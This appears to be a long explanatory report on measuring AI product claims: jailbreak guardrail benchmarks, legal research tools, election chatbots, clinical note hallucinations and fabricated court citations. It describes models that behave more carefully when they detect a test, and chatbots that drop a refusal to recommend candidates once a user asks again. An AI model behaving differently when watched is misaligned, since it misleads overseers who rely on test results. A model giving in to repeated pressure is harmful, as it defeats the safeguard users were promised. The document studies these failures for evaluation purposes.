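A guardrail's detection rate means little unless we also know how much the guardrail hinders ordinary users, since one that blocks every message stops every attack. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaking, proposes judging them on security, efficiency and utility.

A benchmark can measure a guardrail's security in two ways. The pass rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through. The attack success rate is the share that get through and also draw a harmful response from the model behind it. Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks to a chatbot whose model would refuse 80 of them without a guardrail. The guardrail stops 50 attacks, including ten of the 20 that would have worked. The pass rate is 50% and the attack success rate is 10%. A vendor that advertised "only 10% of attacks succeed" would be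 taking credit for the model's refusals, and a customer who used the guardrail with a model that refuses fewer attacks would see more of them succeed.

Efficiency covers the delay the guardrail adds and the extra computer memory it uses. The delay is the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it. Delay affects safety as well as convenience, because a bank that finds its assistant too slow may switch off some of the checks. Utility is measured by the false positive rate on harmless messages.

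As with Evolv's scanners, the figures are useful together only if they come from the same setting.

### Guardrail results by domain

Guardrails can perform well in one field and poorly in another. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 of them for *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark built from more than 150 written policies, including social media rules, guidance from bar associations and reports from financial regulators. They used an AI model to extract over 1,000 rules, and other AI models wrote examples that broke each rule, along with harmless examples on the same subject. The harmless examples test whether a guardrail can tell, for instance, a question about money laundering from a request for help with it.

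These are the detection rates for five of the guardrails in five domains:

| | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 86% | 74% | 84% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard (Allen AI) | 77% | 64% | 65% | 50% | 86% |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 61% | 66% | 23% | 29% | 76% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 53% | 33% | 44% | 37% | 80% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

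Azure's results were near zero mostly because it is designed to detect content such as hate speech and violence, not forged court documents. The results give a law firm reason to buy a different product, but they don't show that Azure fails to detect the content it was designed for.

Amazon's guardrail caught 80% of the cybersecurity examples and 33% of the legal ones, so a law firm shouldn't expect the "up to 88%" that AWS claims without a test on legal material. The results don't refute that claim, because AWS may have tested different content, has since updated the product, and lets customers add their own forbidden topics.

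Newer versions were not always better. LlamaGuard 2 caught 53% of the examples that broke rules drawn from the EU's AI Act, but LlamaGuard 4 caught less than 4%. Over the same period, detection in online communities rose from 49% to 60%. An update can therefore make a vendor's earlier claim false for some customers while improving the product for others.

Kang and colleagues' main measure is the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged items that are really harmful:

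F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Vendors like F1 because it is a single number, but a useless product can get a respectable score. On a test set that is half harmful, a filter that blocked everything would have a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%, giving it an F1 score of 67%. Amazon's guardrail scored only 64% in finance, though its errors followed a far more sensible pattern. F1, like precision, depends on how common harmful items are.

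### Ten guardrails on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten guardrail models that anyone can download, using 1,445 prompts (1,300 from public collections and 145 new). Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy (85.3%), followed by WildGuard-7B (82.8%) and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (81.0%).

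Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. That is a drop of 57.2 percentage points (sometimes written as 57.2% in Young's paper), or 63% of the original score. The new set is small, but its margin of error is about 8 points, far too little to explain the drop.

Part of the fall in some guardrails' scores has a simpler cause. By the paper's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the 145 new ones were. A guardrail that let everything through would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones without performing any differently. Detection rates avoid this problem, and Young's other figures are enough to estimate them. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones, so its fall is real. LlamaGuard-3-8B fell 26 points in accuracy, from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it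 caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Its score fell because the second set gave it fewer harmless prompts to get right. (The paper's breakdown by source lists 100 more harmless prompts than its total, but the published accuracy figures fit the total.)

Young concludes that performance on new prompts should matter more than overall accuracy, and singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which dropped only 6.5 points, from 56.2% on public prompts to 49.7% on new ones. It beat Qwen3Guard, which scored 33.8% on the new prompts, but it also wrongly blocked about a quarter of the harmless prompts. A small drop is not a reason to buy a product when both scores are mediocre.

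Some of Granite's errors also depend on how the customer sets it up. Granite correctly flagged about half of the harmful prompts and marked 12.5% as safe, so it must have given no clear verdict on the rest, which Young counted as errors. A customer could block every message without a clear verdict, which would stop more harmful messages but also more harmless ones. In about 11% of its responses, Granite answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in about 14%. Some of those answers contained the harmful content that the guardrail was supposed to stop.

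A guardrail's score can also depend on the instructions it is given. Google's ShieldGemma-2B scored from 48.6% to 69.3% with seven different sets of instructions, while Qwen3Guard's score stayed within one point. A vendor could honestly report 69.3% for ShieldGemma, but a customer who wrote its own instructions might get closer to 49%.

Young wrote the new prompts and acknowledges that they may favour the kinds of attack expected to succeed. The prompts are all in English, and each is a single message rather than a conversation. The comparison leaves out commercial services because their terms restrict this sort of testing. Vendors with such terms can publish their own detection rates while limiting outsiders' ability to check them, so a buyer has reason to ask for permission to run an independent test.

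Any fixed list of prompts also understates what a determined attacker can do, because the attacker can adapt and the list can't.

### A test that is no guide to live traffic

Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026), from the software company EPAM Systems, say plainly what their guardrail test does not show. In *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, they tested a filter that checks draft emails for private data and forbidden promises before anyone sends them. They labelled 29 drafts and reported a precision of 0.733, a detection rate of 0.688 and a false-block rate of 0.308. Only one set of counts fits all three figures:

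| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 drafts with a violation | 11 | 5 |
| 13 acceptable drafts | 4 | 9 |

With so few drafts, the results are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 41% to 89%. Reporting three decimal places implies far more precision than the test had.

The mix of test drafts is a bigger problem than the small sample. The researchers included some clear violations and some clean drafts, then wrote the rest to expose the filter's weaknesses. They warn that the figures describe the ways the filter fails, "not their frequency on unfiltered real traffic". The mix largely determined the result. If the researchers had added 20 more obvious violations and the filter had caught them all, its detection rate would have risen from 69% to 86% with no change to the filter.

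Engineers can use a test like this to find the filter's faults. The filter looks for fixed patterns, and it missed violations whose form was not on its list. It also wrongly blocked drafts containing harmless numbers that looked like sensitive ones, such as a 16-digit order reference that resembled a card number. But neither a vendor advertising the filter nor a competitor attacking it could use the 69% as a rate for ordinary email. To estimate that rate, they would need a random sample of real drafts.

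### Contamination and awareness of being tested

A benchmark loses value when its questions enter a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. This often happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the web and people post benchmarks there. A developer can produce much the same effect without copying any questions, by training the model on examples in the same style until it handles that style and little else.

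Young suspects contamination in the guardrail results but says the test can't prove it. The new prompts may have been harder or different in kind, so the cause could be distribution shift instead of memorisation. A better test would compare published and unpublished questions that the same people wrote in the same way at the same time. Artificial Analysis did something close to this with 86 models on AA-Omniscience. The average difference between scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points, which is good evidence that publishing part of the benchmark had not yet inflated scores.

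Benchmark builders can also keep most of the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and held back the rest. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes, and the audit of *Humanity's First Exam* found faults in nearly half the groups it examined. Buyers have to trust the tester, so it matters more that the tester is independent of the vendor.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The written reasoning of recent models sometimes includes a remark that a prompt looks like an evaluation. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in everyday use. Benchmark prompts can be easy to recognise because they tend to resemble one another more than real questions do, as Kaur found for collections of harmful prompts. This is likely to be a bigger problem for a general-purpose chatbot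 than for a small filter that only sorts messages into safe and unsafe.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, because a model can recognise the style of a test without having seen the questions. Testers can make recognition harder by using real customer messages, with private details removed, and can check for it by reading the model's reasoning. They can also compare the model's error rate in the test with its error rate on similar messages in ordinary use. If it makes many more errors in ordinary use, the benchmark score doesn't support a claim about the product customers use.

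## Independent tests of products on sale

Outsiders can also test a finished product by using it as a customer would, with its database, standing instructions and filters in place. Vendors often object, sometimes correctly, that the tester used the wrong product or settings.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

By early 2024 the two largest legal publishers were selling AI research assistants and telling lawyers that retrieval had largely solved hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from Lexis+ AI. A Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's assistant. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025) tested both companies' products. All but one of the researchers were at Stanford University.

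The researchers assembled 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers, and 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels. The researchers registered the questions in March 2024, before the test, so nobody could accuse them of keeping only the ones the tools got wrong. They pasted each question into the products by hand.

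They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect, meaning it contained anything false, or "misgrounded", meaning it was correct but cited a source that did not support it or did not apply. They counted refusals, and correct answers with no citation for their main points, as incomplete.

This standard is stricter than a groundedness check, which would pass a faithful summary of an overruled case. The researchers counted such a summary as a hallucination because the case is no longer law. In one of their examples, Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it linked to a real case written by another judge.

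One of three graders marked each answer. A fourth then marked a random sample of 48 without seeing the earlier marks or talking to the other graders, and agreed with the earlier marks on 41 (a kappa of 0.77). This agreement is good evidence that the definitions were clear enough for someone else to apply. Hiding the product's name is a separate precaution, which would stop a grader from favouring one company.

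### What the Stanford researchers found

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error on a rate of 17% is about five percentage points either way. That is too wide to rank products with similar rates, but narrow enough to test a claim of "nearly zero". A tool with a 1% hallucination rate would have hallucinated on about two questions. Westlaw's did so on about 67, a difference too large for disagreements between graders to explain.

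Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but only because Ask Practical Law AI so often gave no usable answer. Among complete answers, the rates were about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

Longer answers also have more room for error, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219. If Lexis+ AI had kept the same error rate per word but written as much as Westlaw, roughly a quarter of its answers would have contained a hallucination. Length could therefore explain about half of the gap between their hallucination rates, though the reason may not matter to a lawyer who has to check every sentence.

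All three legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which supports the vendors' view that retrieval helps. But the researchers ran GPT-4 without a search tool and told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", to make its answers comparable with those of the legal tools. A chatbot with web search might have made fewer errors, so the result doesn't show how much better the legal tools were than the chatbots lawyers could buy.

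### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's assistant because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access three times. They instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's guidance articles rather than its full collection of cases and statutes. In a statement quoted in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Thomson Reuters said of Ask Practical Law AI that researching primary law was "not its intended use" and that Westlaw's assistant was the right tool.

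The objection was partly fair, and it probably explains most of the incomplete answers. It doesn't excuse the hallucinations, since a tool that lacks the right sources can decline to answer. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's assistant, which the company had said was the right product to test. In new results published on 30 May, it hallucinated about twice as often as the product they had tested first.

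Thomson Reuters replied that its own testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Both that figure and Stanford's 42% could be right if customers mostly ask easier questions. For example, if one customer question in eight is as hard as the Stanford questions and the tool answers 97% of the others accurately, its overall accuracy would be about 90%.

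Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately hard and that their rates do not estimate how often the tools hallucinate in ordinary use. They were testing the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem. They also point out that only the vendors know what customers ask. Thomson Reuters could have settled the question of ordinary use by publishing its grading rules and a random sample of customer questions with private details removed. The researchers noted that neither company had published clear evidence for its claims.

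In a statement quoted by Legal Dive, LexisNexis said that nobody from the study had contacted it and that its own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination". It also said that "linked" means a user can open the reference through a hyperlink. Magesh and colleagues argue that, under that reading, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would also be "hallucination-free".

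LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertises a more favorable result from the same study, that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI. The arithmetic is right (65% against about 20%), but the maker of Ask Practical Law AI said it was not built for these questions, and the two products hallucinated equally often. A vendor that uses an independent test to compare its product with a rival has little basis for dismissing the error rate from the same test.

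### How long a test result lasts

The Stanford results are now more than two years old. The researchers noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing while they were testing it, and LexisNexis released a second-generation version soon afterwards. LLRX (2026), a legal technology site, advises reading the study "with caution in 2026" because it seems to cover older versions of the products. The same article notes that a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One brief can't show how often the newer tools make mistakes, but it is a reason not to assume that they have stopped making them.

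The study remains good evidence about what the companies advertised in 2024. But neither critics nor LexisNexis can use it to show that the current product hallucinates on 17% of hard questions or answers 65% of them accurately.

Rerunning the same questions on the new version could overstate its improvement, because a vendor could have corrected those particular answers without improving the rest. The researchers withheld a random half of their questions from publication to allow such retests, but testing a closed product requires sending the questions to its vendor, so both companies have already received all 202. New questions written to the same plan would be a safer test, but lawyers would have to grade the new answers, which is the expensive part.

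### Who agrees to be tested

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tests legal products with the vendors' consent. Its first report, in February 2025, covered tools from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow on tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. Its October report, *VLAIR* (2025), covered legal research.

Law firms contributed 200 research questions with model answers, and Vals discarded one because it contained a mistake. The vendors never saw the questions, but they helped confirm beforehand that Vals' connection to their product worked. Vals also tested each product only on work it was designed for. These two precautions would make it hard for a vendor to complain afterwards that the setup was faulty or that its product was the wrong tool for the task.

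Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product or human lawyer had produced them. At least two people graded each answer, and a third checked any score of zero. Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%.

| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Three legal AI products and ChatGPT | 74–78% |
| Lawyers working without generative AI | 69% |

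The three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on sources. Accuracy here is a graded score with partial credit, so 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five contained a hallucination, and the score isn't comparable with the Stanford figures. The result doesn't refute claims that other legal products beat chatbots, but it suggests that such claims go out of date quickly, because by 2025 the chatbot could search the web.

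The biggest vendors are missing from Vals AI's benchmark. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason, while vLex agreed to take part and then withdrew before publication. Vals' terms allow vendors to withdraw in this way. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public.

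Letting vendors withdraw distorts the picture of the market, even though each published score stays the same. Suppose eight products score 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. If the four lowest withdraw, the published average rises from 72.5 to 82.5, and the product that came fourth of eight appears to have come last. A vendor may have other reasons for leaving, so a withdrawal isn't proof of a bad score. Vals could help buyers by naming every product it tested, even without the scores.

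Without such a right, however, fewer vendors might cooperate, and testing a product without its maker's help is difficult. LexisNexis' terms prohibited automated access to its service, which is one reason Magesh and colleagues at Stanford used only 202 questions. They found that newer companies such as Harvey restricted access even more. Large customers can run their own trials. The law firm Paul Weiss tested Harvey but published no figures, so smaller firms learned little from the trial.

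Vals also discloses that at least one of the vendors it tested is a customer. Blind grading reduces the risk of favouritism in the scores, but not in earlier decisions, such as which kinds of question to include.

### Seven chatbots on voting rules

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published results from a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The consultancy Dewey Digital ran the test with questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording was close to what voters type. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% contained a mistake that could mislead a voter,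 for example into missing a deadline.

The average describes none of the products well. On these questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Gardner, the nonprofit's founder, doesn't give the October sample size in her announcement, so readers can't calculate margins of error for these rates.

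For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) asked the companies to respond to the findings. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises their replies. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic objected that the testers had run some of their tests through its API, the interface developers use to connect their own software to Claude, and that some safeguards may not have been active there. The testers replied that they had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the website and found them comparable.

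Both sides have a point. A chatbot's website typically adds standing instructions, search settings and filters that a developer using the API may not get. Anthropic said it had recently changed the default instructions on its website to improve answers to people asking for voting advice, and that change would not necessarily reach other companies' software built on Claude. But Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been missing, when it could have run the same questions on its website and published the results.

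The testers' comparison of the API and the website would answer the objection if it was large enough, but they have released no numbers. If they sent 100 questions to each and 33 of the API's answers were wrong, the margin of error on the difference in error rates would be about 13 percentage points. The website's true error rate could then be as low as 20% and the results might still look comparable.

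### Why the configuration has to be stated

The same argument arose in 2024, when Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* tested models' election answers through APIs. A Meta spokesman called the analysis "meaningless" because the public did not use that version of its model. Proof News replied that voters may use it unknowingly through apps that other companies build.

The right route depends on the claim. If a company advertises its chatbot to the public, the tester should use the public website or app. If it sells access to developers, the tester should use the API, where safeguards that exist only on the website don't apply. A hospital that builds an assistant on a vendor's API needs a test of the API, even if the vendor's own chatbot is good.

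*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, gives enough detail for a reader to judge how closely its tests matched the products people use. In June 2026 the researchers tested six chatbots, using model versions available to the public for free and naming each one. They switched web search on, left other settings at their defaults, set the location to the relevant state and asked each question with no conversation history. They tested five of the six through an API and warn that these may have lacked the election safeguards in the consumer products. They had to test Meta's by hand in its chatbot, so they don't treat its results as directly comparable.

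GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary voter questions in English, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64%. Claude's other 36% includes answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, so it doesn't confirm the nonprofit's finding that a third of Claude's answers were "wrong or outdated". The two groups also tested in different months, and Gardner names the products without their model versions.

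Language mattered as much as many technical settings. Across the six chatbots, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. A vendor that has tested only in English has no evidence for an accuracy claim aimed at Spanish speakers. The chatbots resisted misleading questions well in English, and none endorsed the false claims in more than 4% of its answers.

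Testing the finished product can also reveal problems in its sources. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test of six chatbots using an address in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. The chatbots often made errors because they cited websites that contained false information and seemed to be partly AI-written. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships to supply trusted election information. The partnerships may have helped, but a vendor needs test results like these, not just a list of sources, before it tells users its answers are reliable.

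### Testing a safeguard as sold

NPR also tested whether five chatbots would tell people whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to a user with liberal views and to one with conservative views. None did so for a user described as independent.

OpenAI said that the experiment set out to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of Claude's US conversations in one week of September. Those are good reasons not to treat four out of five as a failure rate. But a single list of recommended candidates disproves a claim that a chatbot never recommends them, and at a rate of 0.01%, ten million conversations would include 1,000 such requests. A vendor that wants to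 advertise this safeguard should test it with follow-up questions, because a chatbot that refuses once and then complies offers little protection.

Outsiders have also tested commercial guardrails. Kang and colleagues, for example, tested Amazon's and Microsoft's. Configuration matters even more for guardrails than for chatbots because the customer sets so much of it. Two careful testers could choose different settings and report very different detection rates for the same product.

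A usable report would describe the test setup alongside the error rates, for example "Standard tier, every content filter at its highest setting, grounding threshold 0.7, no custom topics, English text, tested 2–6 November 2026." Since many customers never change the defaults, the tester should run the product once with the default settings and once with the settings the vendor recommends. Letting the vendor check the recommended settings in advance, without seeing the test messages, would remove the most likely objection to the result.

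Customers can run a small version of this test themselves. Before signing a contract, a bank could ask for a trial account, set the guardrail up as it plans to use it, and test it on a few hundred real messages that its staff have already labelled. The results will show whether a filter advertised as blocking "up to 88%" blocks 80% or 40% of what the bank wants to stop.

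## Records from systems in use

A test covers the situations its designers thought of. Customers also use a product in ways the designers didn't foresee, with bad microphones, odd questions and conversations that last all night, and they use it far more than testers could. Pieces' software wrote more than a million summaries in seven months, enough in principle to reveal errors too rare for an ordinary test to find. But nobody checks most of those summaries the way a tester would, so complaints and incident reports capture only some of the errors.

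Error reports from staff are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, because doctors who spot an error usually just fix it and see the next patient. Suppose a hospital's staff report 12 hallucinations in 50,000 notes, or about one in 4,200. If doctors notice half the hallucinations and report one in twenty of those they notice, the true number is 480, or nearly one per hundred notes. A vendor that advertised the reported rate would understate the true rate by a factor of 40.

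### The clinical summary study

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries go as low as 1.47%. That figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, who all worked for the note-taking company Tortus. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each using 25 transcripts, mostly of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

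Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 contained a hallucination. The doctors classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. They also found 1,712 omissions, 286 of them major, among the 49,590 transcript sentences. A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but there were over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a vendor that reports only hallucinations leaves out most of the major errors.

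The 1.47% is a rate per sentence, and the notes averaged 29 sentences. If errors fell at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one.

It is also an average over all 18 experiments, including some that tested unsuccessful ideas. When the researchers had the model list the facts before writing the note, they counted 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with four under an earlier prompt. In another experiment, notes written by clinicians had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions.

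Tortus advertises a 75% reduction in major hallucinations and cites this study. Major hallucinations fell from four in 25 notes to one in 25 after a change of prompt. If the two prompts were equally good, a split of the five errors at least this favourable to the new prompt would occur by chance about 19% of the time. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so even a larger sample would give weak support for a claim about today's product.

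### Tortus's figures from real consultations

Tortus later tested its correction system on real consultations. Khalil explains that from September to December 2025, the system ran in the background and proposed corrections to notes in which the company's detector had found unsupported statements. By the company's count, 34% of notes had no detected hallucinations before correction and over 86% had none afterwards. The corrections never reached clinicians, so the 86% describes the notes they would have received with corrections applied. They actually received the uncorrected notes, about two-thirds of which contained something the detector had flagged.

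Part of the difference between two-thirds of notes and 1.47% of sentences comes from the unit. If the real notes also averaged 29 sentences and errors fell at random, an error rate of about 3.7% per sentence would affect two-thirds of the notes. The remaining difference, between 3.7% and 1.47%, could come from harder consultations or from a detector that flags statements the doctors in the study would have accepted.

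The same detector finds the errors and decides whether the correction has removed them, so the score can't include errors the detector misses. Suppose a set of notes contains 1,000 hallucinations and the detector catches 800. If the system removes 93% of those, the detector will find 56 left and report a 93% reduction. But the 200 it missed are still there, so 256 remain and the true reduction is 74%. False alarms also distort the score, because deleting a true statement that the detector wrongly flagged improves the score even though it makes the note worse. Khalil acknowledges that the detector doesn't yet reliably catch subtler errors, such as contradictions within a note.

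Clinicians could measure the true reduction by comparing a random sample of corrected notes with the consultations, without seeing the detector's verdicts. Tortus's policy is not to store notes or transcripts, which protects patients but prevents anyone from checking the count later. The comparison would require some patients to agree to an exception.

The published totals also conflict. In one version of the post, Khalil reports 81,253 detected hallucinations but more than 130,000 consultations with at least one each, which is impossible. In the other, he reports 193,410 hallucinations in more than 150,000 consultations. He says the system fully corrected 81% of those notes, which leaves at least 28,500 with an error, but also that it removed 92.7% of the hallucinations, which leaves only about 14,100 errors. The figures presumably cover different sets of notes, but Khalil doesn't explain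 which in either version. The improvement may well be real, but a regulator asking for the kind of records Workado must keep would want these totals reconciled first.

Khalil also compares Tortus with three competitors on 50 general practice consultations. Tortus produced 43 notes without hallucinations (86%), and the closest competitor, Tandem, produced 37 (74%). The margin of error on the difference is about 15 percentage points, so the test doesn't establish which product is better. If Tortus's own detector did the scoring, Tortus also had an advantage, because its notes had already been through that detector.

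Tortus's marketing presents the 92.7% as a result from live use, and its home page adds that the system removes anything unsupported "before a clinician ever sees it". But the number matches the one from the background test, in which nothing was removed before clinicians saw it. If Tortus has since switched the corrections on, it should be able to publish a newer figure. The company labels the 92.7% as a share of "detected" hallucinations, but the promise on its home page isn't limited to those detected.

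### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals have published some data, but not much about accuracy. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI note-taker for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of these for hallucinations, omissions and other faults, and scored each fault for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The physicians had no product to sell, which is an advantage over Tortus's figures. But by the rule of three, even finding no dangerous errors in 356 notes would not rule out a rate of one in 120. The rated notes may also be unrepresentative, since a doctor who has just read a bad note has more reason to fill in a survey.

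A medical group avoided that problem by having clinicians audit random notes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent, and that the clinicians considered the tool safe as long as somebody reviewed each note before submission. However, the clinicians were auditing their own notes, and a doctor who missed an error when she signed a note may well miss it again. The paper also notes that vendors' algorithms are proprietary, which makes independent validation difficult.

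Most studies of these products in use measure time saved and workload. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use them, argues that the published evidence doesn't show whether doctors catch the errors. Regulators haven't supplied that evidence either. Tortus took part in a trial programme for medical AI run by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies did all the testing and analysis themselves. The regulator helped to frame the questions and advised on methods.

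The 2024 pilot also used a figure supplied by the vendor, the share of each note that physicians edited. This is easy to collect but hard to interpret. A doctor who rewrites a correct note in her own style may change 40% of it, while one who corrects a dose from 5 mg to 0.5 mg changes two characters. If a note has no edits, it may be perfect, or the physician may not have read it.

A hospital could learn more by having someone other than the treating doctor check both the AI draft and the signed version of 300 random notes against recordings. If the drafts contained 60 errors and the signed notes 24, the doctors caught 60% of the errors. The vendor should base its product's error rate on the 60, because using the 24 that reached patients' records would credit the product with the doctors' corrections.

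### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings are easier to study because they are public and the opposing lawyer has a reason to check them. The French lawyer and researcher Charlotin keeps the best-known list, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list had 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal data company Vaquill counted 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. People without a lawyer account for about 60% of the American entries, and some entries record only a warning.

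Counts also vary by source. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared Charlotin's 1,058 American cases with 889 marked on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. The total also depends on what is counted. Law360 Canada reports 211 non-existent cases cited across 111 Canadian decisions, and a headline could use either number.

All these counts miss errors that nobody noticed and errors that a judge noticed but didn't write about. They also miss most of the court system. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw.

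Specialist legal tools also appear in the records. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer had used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel to draft his briefs. The judges grew suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations that were not in the cited sources, and a claim that the court had reversed a sentencing increase it had upheld. The lawyer admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he hadn't checked the draft properly. The court removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal. The sources cited for the three quotations were real, so software that only checks whether citations exist would have passed them all.

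Adding up such cases doesn't show how often each tool makes mistakes. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Only 34 identified the tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six, LexisNexis's in three, and CoCounsel, which she listed separately, in one. A year later, Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of 587 such entries. About 57 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers.

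ChatGPT's larger number of cases may only mean that more lawyers use it. Suppose lawyers had drafted a million filings with ChatGPT and 100,000 with specialist products. ChatGPT's 57 cases and the specialist products' 35 would then be rates of about 6 and 35 per 100,000 filings, so the specialist products would look six times worse. If the filing totals were swapped, they would look 16 times better. A vendor therefore can't cite its small number of cases as proof of accuracy unless it also gives the number of filings, and its critics can't treat those cases as an error rate.

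Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. That would improve the count of cases but wouldn't show how many filings were drafted with AI.

### A rate from 111 million references

Scientific papers make it possible to calculate an error rate, because anyone can count their references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large indexes of published work. Some references had failed to match even before ChatGPT existed, because of misprints or obscure sources. The researchers used that earlier failure rate as a baseline and attributed only the excess to AI. By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a site for biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which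 covers social science and law.

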